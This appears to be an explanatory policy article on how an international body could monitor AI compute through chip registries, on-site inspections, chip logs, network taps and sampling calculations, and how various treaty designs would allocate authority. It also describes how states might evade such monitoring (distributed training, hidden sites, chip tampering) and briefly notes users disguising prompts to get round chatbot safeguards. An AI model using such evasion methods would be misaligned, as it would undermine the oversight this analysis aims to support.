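# International institutions for monitoring AI compute and their integration effects

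## What is AI compute, and why monitor it internationally?

AI compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers, officials and some AI companies have discussed creating an international body to monitor it. Its staff would count the chips, visit the sites that house them and check how the largest installations are being used. No such body exists as of December 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, reports that computer scientists are still discussing a model in which an international body would receive advance notice of large training runs. Predictions about how such a body would develop are therefore inferences from theories of how states come to share authority and from the history of older inspectorates.

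### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, called graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one task. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips, with its power supply and cooling. A cluster can span several sites, and a data centre may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre whether or not a network joins them.

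The computing used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding two numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty).

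Hardware speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. A training run's total operations equal the hardware's average speed multiplied by the length of the run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a US executive order of October 2023 that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The next administration revoked the order. A cluster running constantly at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, but real clusters do not sustain their maximum speed.

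Chips also differ in performance, so a simple count is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database instead uses H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3. The unit is based on published specifications, and real performance differs from them. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. The largest single site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.475 million by Epoch AI's estimate, and 1,246 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, had some 81,000 early that month. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000, according to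 Epoch AI.

Training produces a model. In pre-training, software processes an enormous body of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Post-training then makes the model more useful, traditionally with far less compute. Running the finished model is called inference. Answering one user takes a minute fraction of the compute that training took, but models have a great many users, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute was already used for inference. Training and inference look different to an outside observer. Inference runs continuously, while a frontier training run, meaning one for the most capable models of its day, is a large and rare event. When Belfield wrote, only a few companies could attempt one, once or twice a year.

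### Why compute and not data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a regulator could in principle monitor any of these. But anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it for free, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Skill is hard to quantify, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track people. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and has finite capacity, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Chips also have published specifications, so a monitor can calculate a site's total capacity.

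Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and add a fourth, the concentration of the supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods under international nuclear export guidelines has between 6 and 59. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A monitor with access to a few factories and a few owners would therefore cover most of the hardware.

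Epoch AI's work is a rough test of whether AI compute can be detected from outside, because it counts data centers without any right to enter them. Its researchers start from announcements and news reports, then study satellite images and building permits, and often infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). By September 2026, they covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

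These outside estimates are impressive, but they fall well short of an inspection. About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Colossus 2 ranked second on 6 November 2026, at 946 megawatts, and first in the 23 November update, at 1,246 megawatts. The gap between those figures is within the stated margin of error. An error that large is tolerable in a ranking, but it makes the estimates useless for auditing a declaration, which is a state's or operator's formal statement of the compute it has. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues concede that some data centres may lie underground or inside other industrial plants, and that even at a known site, outsiders can learn about the AI work only if the owner reports on it.

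### Where compute misleads

Governments care about a model's capability and can use compute as a stand-in for it. Belfield explains that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, whereas they know beforehand roughly how much compute they will use. Governments can therefore set a compute threshold, above which a duty to declare, a check or a ban applies. The threshold in force under the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

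Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute every year, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also distil someone else's model (train a smaller model to imitate it) or fine-tune it on new data, typically using less than 1% of the original compute.

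A second difficulty is that a training run no longer needs a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates tend to confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet with nobody in charge. Both benefit from methods that reduce communication between chips, often by a factor of up to 500. The same methods would help a developer split one run among several cloud providers to avoid detection.

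The risk that decentralised training will evade monitoring depends on who is using it. Epoch AI found that decentralised training was growing about twentyfold a year, but thought its developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* shows that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but would probably build bigger single sites first. These forecasts are about firms looking for the cheapest way to train legally. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a state that is secretly breaking a ban and would accept much less efficient training to stay hidden. They think monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centres to catch such a state, and give 5,000 chips as an example of an amount that could contribute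 to a large run.

The newest problem is compute used after initial training. A developer can have a model reason at greater length, or produce many answers and keep the best. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when it runs. The training thresholds Ansari surveys, including the EU's, impose no duties on inference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that measured performance depends on how much compute testers allow the model, so a single score does not describe what it can do.

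All this is a stronger objection to thresholds for training runs than to counting chips. A model that reasons for longer still needs chips, and a training run spread over twelve sites needs at least as many as a run at one. Kryś and colleagues expect compute to stay important for much the same reason. A monitor would, however, have more to look at. If states set up a body to watch a handful of giant training runs, and inference keeps growing as a source of capability, its staff would have a good argument for also watching the everyday operation of data centres. This is one way the body's work might widen without anyone having planned it.

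### What monitoring would be for

A government can monitor the compute on its own territory, and Scher and Thiergart allow that this might be enough. If the United States kept its lead through export controls and protected its developers' model weights well enough against theft, it could control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term. The case for international monitoring begins when more than one state can build such systems and each could gain by secretly breaking a promise. Companies can also avoid purely national checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes.

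The access a monitor needs depends on what states want it to do. Warning of large training runs requires the least access. In the scheme the Advisory Board outlines, a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access to them. A monitor would need to know who is training, where and on what scale, but would not need to see the code.

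Tracking exported chips means checking where they are, regardless of what they are computing. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or monitors could verify the location of future chips by measuring how long they take to respond to distant servers. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states without a certified system of AI regulation by barring them from importing the most advanced chips.

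Enforcing a cap is much harder, because the monitor has to establish that no training run above the cap took place at any site or combination of sites. It would need records of how operators had used their chips' computing time and a way to check those records, such as rerunning part of the declared work. The number of sites affected depends on the level of the cap, and proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name thresholds. The strictest would license or monitor training from 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Two others would prohibit it only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

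Those two proposals would also limit hardware speed, which would give inspectors time to find a violation before it is complete, provided that nobody can secretly join several clusters together. A cluster would need at least 116 days to reach the forbidden total under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and more than three years under Miotti's, which is ten times lower.

An exact inventory of chips would be of little help in checking safety rules, because a monitor has to examine the model itself. Two governments relying on a safety test would need to know that the model tested was the model in use, and neither would want to hand over its weights to find out. Even if they could confirm this, they would depend on tests whose science Scher and Thiergart describe as in its early stages.

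Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research before anyone can use them. Physical access can often replace them, and inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if states let them in. So in the near future, the limits of monitoring will depend largely on what states permit.

### Consent, tasks and authority

In an intergovernmental body, member states keep control of decisions, usually through consent or a veto. An organisation with supranational authority can bind states or firms without the consent of each state concerned, much as a residents' association may bill a household for repairs it voted against. One organisation can combine the two. For example, states might hold vetoes over its budget while it has binding powers in a narrow technical field.

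Task expansion means that an organisation takes on new work, whether or not its authority over states grows. A compute monitor that began to train national inspectors or publish statistics would be expanding its tasks, but it could still need a government's permission to enter any data centre. If it gained the right to enter data centres over the host state's objections, its authority would grow even if its work stayed the same.

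## What would an international monitoring body do?

Most of the body's work would be record-keeping. Its staff would maintain a list of the world's important AI chips, check that each chip is at its listed location, and try to work out what the chips have been used for. Checking use is the hardest part, because most of the equipment for it either does not exist yet or has never been tested against a state determined to defeat it.

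*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four claims that inspectors must check: that operators have described their large-scale computing accurately, that the work they describe obeys the rules, that they do no other large-scale computing at their declared sites, and that no large sites are undeclared. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim inspectors check least well, so excellent evidence for three of them is of little use without the fourth.

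### Which chips and sites count

An agreement would have to define which chips it covers before a monitoring body could count them. Scher and Thiergart point to US export controls, which already separate AI chips from other processors, and suggest that sites with only a few AI chips could be exempt. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They avoid tying the definition to current chip models because consumers may one day own equally fast hardware. The agreement would probably exclude AI chips in weapons and other mobile devices, since Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that detailed rules for these face severe political obstacles.

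States can agree on definitions without new technology, but the definitions determine how large the body must be. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, which is probably an undercount. IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A compute monitor limited to large sites might have about as many places to visit as the IAEA does. If states lowered the threshold to 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 chips, the estimate would rise to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres. Many of those have few or no AI chips, but inspectors would need a way to rule them out.

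### Declarations and the chip registry

Operators of covered sites would first declare what sites and chips they own and what they use them for. The account of use is far more sensitive, because a full one would, in Baker and colleagues' scheme, include model weights, training data and code, whereas a list of sites and chips is of limited use to a competitor. Operators would submit the weights, data and code through technology that lets inspectors run tests on them without copying them. A declaration commits the operator to a statement that inspectors may later find to be false, but it proves nothing on its own.

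A chip registry would let the body independently check what companies declare. Each entry would record a chip's serial number, type, owner and location. Staff would compile it from the factory's production report, the seller's record of the buyer, customs records of border crossings and the data centre's report of installation. If a manufacturer shipped 50,000 chips to a company that declared only 45,000, inspectors could ask about the other 5,000 by serial number.

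According to *How to Catch a GPU*, tracking new chips is feasible today because so few firms make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so a monitoring body could also compare memory sales with chip output. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, but they still count a tracked supply chain among the projects that governments need to start well before an agreement depends on it.

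The registry's main weakness would be the chips already sold. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further research could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a lot of computing power. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. If the registry covers every new chip, this gap will stop growing and will matter less as the old chips age.

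The registry would establish how many chips a company or state should have, but inspectors would have to visit in person to check whether it still has them.

### Visits to data centres

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes how an inspector would check chips selected at random by serial number. The inspector would read the number on each selected chip to confirm that it is the right one and that the owner has not secretly resold it. They would then collect the chip's activity log and examine the hardware and firmware, the built-in software that controls it, for tampering. Shavit accepts that anyone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination.

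Inspectors would also compare the halls, power supply and cooling equipment with the operator's submitted plans. A hundred thousand H100s need roughly 100 megawatts. If the plans list that many chips but the site has power and cooling for twice as many, the operator would have to explain the difference.

Physical inspection has the best readiness ratings of any method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as "relatively established" and intrusive mainly during setup. It describes random return requests, which require an owner to send back selected chips at short notice, as novel. Shavit similarly proposes that operators who refuse to admit inspectors could remove the storage from a server and ship the rest to a neutral site.

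*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. But the paper cites Brundage and colleagues, who do not consider the most demanding level of AI audit technically or organisationally feasible yet. That level combines short-notice visits with hardware verification, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The favourable ratings apply to counting chips but not to proving that a capable state has left them unaltered.

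### Cameras, seals and sensors

Inspectors would need equipment to monitor data centres between visits. Cameras at the exits and seals on the server racks show whether anyone has moved chips since the last count. The IAEA already uses unattended cameras and machines that count and measure nuclear material automatically, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could install cameras in data centres immediately if they had access.

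Cameras cannot record what a chip computes, so the body would need power meters, which measure how hard the chips are working, or network taps, which copy the data passing between them. Training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, so traffic patterns can help distinguish it from inference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify what the chips are doing if a state were trying to mislead the inspectors.

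They are more hopeful about a physical restriction. An operator would connect, say, 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group a very slow connection to everything outside. Users' questions and the model's answers would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange in training would not. The group could therefore serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Operators could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would never need to see any code, but they would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

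Network taps need more work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a tap that could in principle use off-the-shelf components and fit existing hardware, with all confidential data staying inside the monitored building. The proposal is still being critiqued on paper, and it assumes that guards and access controls already protect the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of how operators used the cluster. Inspectors would still have to determine whether that use was lawful, and the method does not address clusters they don't know about.

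### Checking what the chips ran

Under Shavit's proposal, a chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It would then store a hash of the copy, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same code. The operator would later have to produce the original weights and a transcript of the training run behind them, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would test the transcript, including by re-running parts of it, to check whether it leads to those weights. If it does, they know what data went into the run and how much compute it used.

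Re-running all of the training to check it would take as much compute as the original, and repeating even an honest run does not give exactly the same result. Operators won't hand over their data and weights, so both sides would need a computer that they trust to do the comparison, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish it from AI training. He would exempt some chips at first and press operators to bring more of them into the scheme over time.

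A less detailed method is compute accounting. The operator records every job, inspectors verify a selection, and the two sides then calculate whether enough chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay supporting the network-tap proposal above, objects that such totals provide too little information about whether a state is keeping most of the rules it might agree to. This objection is a good one for rules about safety testing or the kind of model a developer may build, but it is weaker for a simple cap on training compute.

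Some proposals would extend monitoring from counting chips to checking what people ask AI models to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would screen all inference on monitored clusters, including users' prompts and the model's answers, for banned research. Users might disguise their requests, as they already do to get around the safeguards of commercial chatbots.

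Baker and colleagues combine the available methods into six layers. Each would, if fully developed, give separate evidence on all four of their claims.

| Layer | What inspectors would obtain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Versions are on sale, but probably not secure enough against a state; some older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
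| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to check that declared work accounts for all the compute | Needs development, including trusted computers for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready; value depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that inspectors can check against each other | Ready; value depends on how well people lie |
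| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusions | States already do this, but others have difficulty checking the evidence |

The chip features include secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their data to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until much more research is done.

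The six layers would at first give less protection than their number suggests. Whistleblowing and interviews fail if staff are loyal or frightened enough, and network taps and sensors may depend on trusted computing clusters that nobody has built. An agreement signed tomorrow would rely on inspections, cameras, insiders and spies. Of these, protection for insiders is the easiest to arrange. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which presents recent papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, singles it out as easy to introduce and requiring no technical research.

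### How often inspectors must look

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs achieve only part of that speed. If this site achieves 40%, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days) and 10²⁴ FLOP in 25,000 seconds (about 7 hours).

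If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector who visits every two weeks will find a forbidden run before it is half finished. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the strictest published proposal, a run could finish in about seven hours, too quickly for any realistic schedule of visits to catch it in progress. Larger sites are harder to monitor this way because they finish sooner. At the same utilisation, Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, would need about two days for the 10²⁶ run and less than half an hour for the 10²⁴ run.

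Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to break the rules and the point when it has enough material for a bomb. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the equivalent interval for some important changes to an AI system could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months, and that nobody knows yet.

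Catching a run afterwards is easier, provided that the records survive, because inspectors can then check a random sample of chips. If someone has tampered with a fraction q of the chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of them is about (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1% affected, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected chip. With 0.1% affected, the same chance takes a sample of about 3,000. The size of the site hardly matters, so a sample of 300 is about as informative at a site with a million chips as at one with 100,000.

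The larger sample is often unnecessary because a small group of chips computes slowly. At the example site, 0.1% is 100 chips, which would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 79 years to reach 10²⁶. If inspectors checked 300 chips on each monthly visit, they would make nine visits in those 290 days and have a 93% chance of finding an affected chip. Small, frequent samples can replace a single large one as long as the signs of tampering don't disappear between visits.

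Shavit's own calculation also accounts for the chance that a chip saved a snapshot during the forbidden run. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of participating chips would have at least one after a month. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check only about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a run that size would occupy about 4,000 chips even if it were spread over a whole year. For a run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to check nearly 3,000 chips. These figures assume that the run continues to at least twice the permitted amount, since a snapshot saved before the run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

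A lower threshold also requires more checks, and therefore more inspectors. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. The body would then need about 232 inspectors to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. He also assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is equivalent to 30 million H100s, about one and a half times the total that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, although rapid growth may already have closed the gap. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require about two dozen inspectors, and a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP about 2,300.

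Those totals treat all the world's chips as a single pool. If states instead wanted to sample 300 chips a month at every large site, the body would need between three and four inspectors per site, or 1,200 to 4,800 in total, given the 2023 estimate's range for the number of large data centres.

Compute accounting also becomes harder as the limit falls. The example site has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million of them, or nearly 8%, so the operator has to account for at least 92% of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than 0.1%. Meters and spot checks with an error of a few per cent might be good enough for the higher limit but would be useless for the lower one.

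The frequency of visits depends on what states want from them. If they want to learn about a violation within a month or so, a modest inspectorate could make monthly visits, provided the logs are reliable. If they want to stop a small training run before it finishes, they need equipment that monitors continuously and somebody with the power to act within hours. That requires much more authority than an annual audit, and states could come to need it just by lowering the treaty's compute threshold.

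### Which nuclear tools carry over

Proposals for monitoring compute often borrow from the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) matches the agency's inspections, surveillance and accounting with data-centre audits, chip telemetry, component tracking and identity checks on cloud customers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) makes the comparison more systematically by taking 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looking for an equivalent of each for AI models and for compute. Her ratings cover technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and the time required, and she discusses three tools in detail.

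She rates a database of public information highly. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without permission from any state or company. Epoch AI already does part of this work by keeping public records of data centres.

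Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI companies similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and tests. They could add summaries of their compute use, but could stop publishing them at any time.

A physical inventory listing itemises all the material at a nuclear facility by type, quantity, form and location. The AI equivalent would be a confidential report of the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data centre. Krawec gives it a low rating because no organisation can require companies to submit one, not because of technical obstacles. Her ratings mostly reflect what people can do before a monitoring body exists. If states created such a body, the inventory would become central to its work.

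Many of the 24 tools have no good AI counterpart because they depend on measuring nuclear material. After counting items, nuclear inspectors can weigh them and measure their neutrons or gamma rays, with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%. They can also send samples to a laboratory, which reduces the uncertainty to between 0.1% and 1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Environmental sampling can detect traces of undeclared nuclear activity, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. Shavit notes that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data.

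*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that judging an AI system's abilities may require an evaluator as capable as the system, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them. This is a serious objection to having an IAEA-style body certify that models are safe, but a much weaker one to having it count chips, which have serial numbers and don't move unless someone moves them.

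Krawec draws a more general lesson from the way the agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside information. A false report has to be consistent with both of the others to go undetected. A compute monitor could compare registry entries, site visits and satellite images in the same way, even if each had gaps.

### Sites nobody declared

All the methods for checking declared chips cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hidden capacity as the part of the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as thresholds fall. Large data centres are hard to miss, but detection becomes much less reliable as sites get smaller, and deliberately concealed sites are even harder to find. Distributed training adds to the problem because several small sites can contribute to one run.

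*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups methods by the access they require. Satellites and intelligence need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, whereas inspectors need its approval. An international body would own few spy satellites, if any, so it would depend heavily on member states to share what they knew, and other members would have to decide whether to believe that information.

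Reliable tracking of new chips would reduce this search. Inspectors would then look for hidden stocks mainly when a state joined, since later chips could not reach an undeclared site without being recorded. They still could not prove that no such site existed; they could only estimate how large an undetected one might plausibly be. Governments would have to decide whether they could accept that risk.

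### Anomalies and findings

Inspectors will constantly find discrepancies, such as a missing serial number, a site that uses more power than its declared work requires, or a re-run that produces slightly different weights. Most will have innocent explanations, and a body that treated each one as a violation would soon lose the cooperation it depends on.

The IAEA usually first asks the state to clarify. It can then repeat its measurements, sometimes while the operator halts a production line for a recount, or request a special inspection with wider access than normal. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for AI, starting with questions and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks in one place, a temporary halt to a cluster, and finally partial penalties. The early stages need no new technology, but somebody must have the authority to order the later ones.

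Even when a violation is clear, the monitoring body may not know who was responsible. A customer may have deceived the cloud company that rented out the chips, the company may have known, or the government may have directed both. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory, since they should usually notice before foreign inspectors do. Failure to report would then count against them. That presumption is reasonable for a company with good records, but it is harsh on a small state that hosts a foreign firm's data centre and has few experts of its own.

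Finally, the body would report its findings. The IAEA refers apparent breaches to states, primarily through the UN Security Council, and leaves the penalties to them. A compute monitor could do the same, but some of the proposed hardware would combine reporting with enforcement. A chip that stops working without a valid licence prevents a violation as well as detecting it. If the body issued these licences, in addition to keeping a registry and sending inspectors, it could shut down a data centre itself rather than only report a problem to governments. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any such shutdown.

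## How could the body be designed, and who would hold power in it?

A body that can order a data centre to shut down needs rules about who gives the order. Four published designs differ widely on this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify national regulators and leave them to regulate companies. Belfield would build an International AI Agency in phases and back it with his Secure Chips Agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would govern a ban on large training runs. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) calls for a permanent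 inspectorate like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own sensors.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states, perhaps starting with a few | Allies first, then others | All states, but only the US and China vote at first | Many states |
| Who inspects | National regulators; the body assesses the regulators | National regulators, later the agency too | The body's staff and US and Chinese inspectors | The body's own inspectors |
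| Who decides on a breach | The body, by refusing a certificate | The agency, by refusing a certificate | The US and China, by consensus | Sensors can trigger an inspection; no rule for the final decision |
| What follows | Other states restrict trade | No imports of advanced chips | Shutdowns, loss of hardware, sanctions, possibly force | No penalties proposed |
| Direct reach over firms | Only where a state asks for it | Little at first | Yes | Yes, through inspections |
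| Cost of leaving | Market access | Advanced chips | Chips, equipment and possibly safety from attack | No rule proposed |

### Certifying the regulators

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would examine a state's laws and regulator, and certify the whole jurisdiction if they meet an agreed minimum standard. Its staff could therefore do most of their work without entering a data centre. The model comes from the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering.

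States would impose the penalties by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Such bans usually suffer from free-riding, because each government would like the others to turn away cheap goods while it keeps buying them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification. A state that quietly resumed trading with an uncertified country would then lose its own certificate, and the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it as well. Members could therefore stop enforcing the rules without penalty only if they agreed to do so together.

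This works only if the certified market is large. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a small founding group without the United States would mostly isolate itself. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether somebody had designed a car or a shirt with an uncertified model.

The design's main advantage is that it protects secrets, because companies would show their code to their own government and foreign inspectors would have little chance to copy it. But the international body would depend on what national regulators passed on, and a regulator may be lenient with a company its government relies on. States with few experts could ask the international body to monitor companies for them, but the largest developers would probably stay under the regulators with the most reason to protect them. The design also leaves out anything built under a state's direct authority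 for military or intelligence purposes.

Belfield would reach a similar system more gradually. The agency would start by testing frontier models and developing the network of national AI safety institutes that allied governments had already formed. Governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin monitoring compliance before it tried out audits and inspections of data centres. Meanwhile, the chip agreement would start with serial numbers and a registry, and later add custody records, random audits and security features in the chips. The registry would give the agency some evidence that doesn't come from the regulator it is judging. Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a registry, but Belfield's scheme depends on having one.

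Access to chips is a strong inducement as long as few countries can make them. It would have less effect on China, which has begun to produce its own. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private partnership. If the governments behind the leading developer also dominated the agency that decides who may buy chips, a state without a certificate would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive.

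Belfield predicts that the existing structures will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes", but governments would still have to agree to move from each of his phases to the next.

### Two governments with a veto

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they think could cause human extinction. The treaty would set the strictest of the published thresholds, banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for training at or above 10²² FLOP. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Any set of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

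The treaty would create two bodies. The Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would set policy and the budget, appoint the director-general and approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice because another state suspects it. It would make these decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, monitor how chips are made and used, and maintain a list of permitted training methods. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, and the change would stand for thirty days unless a Council member vetoed it.

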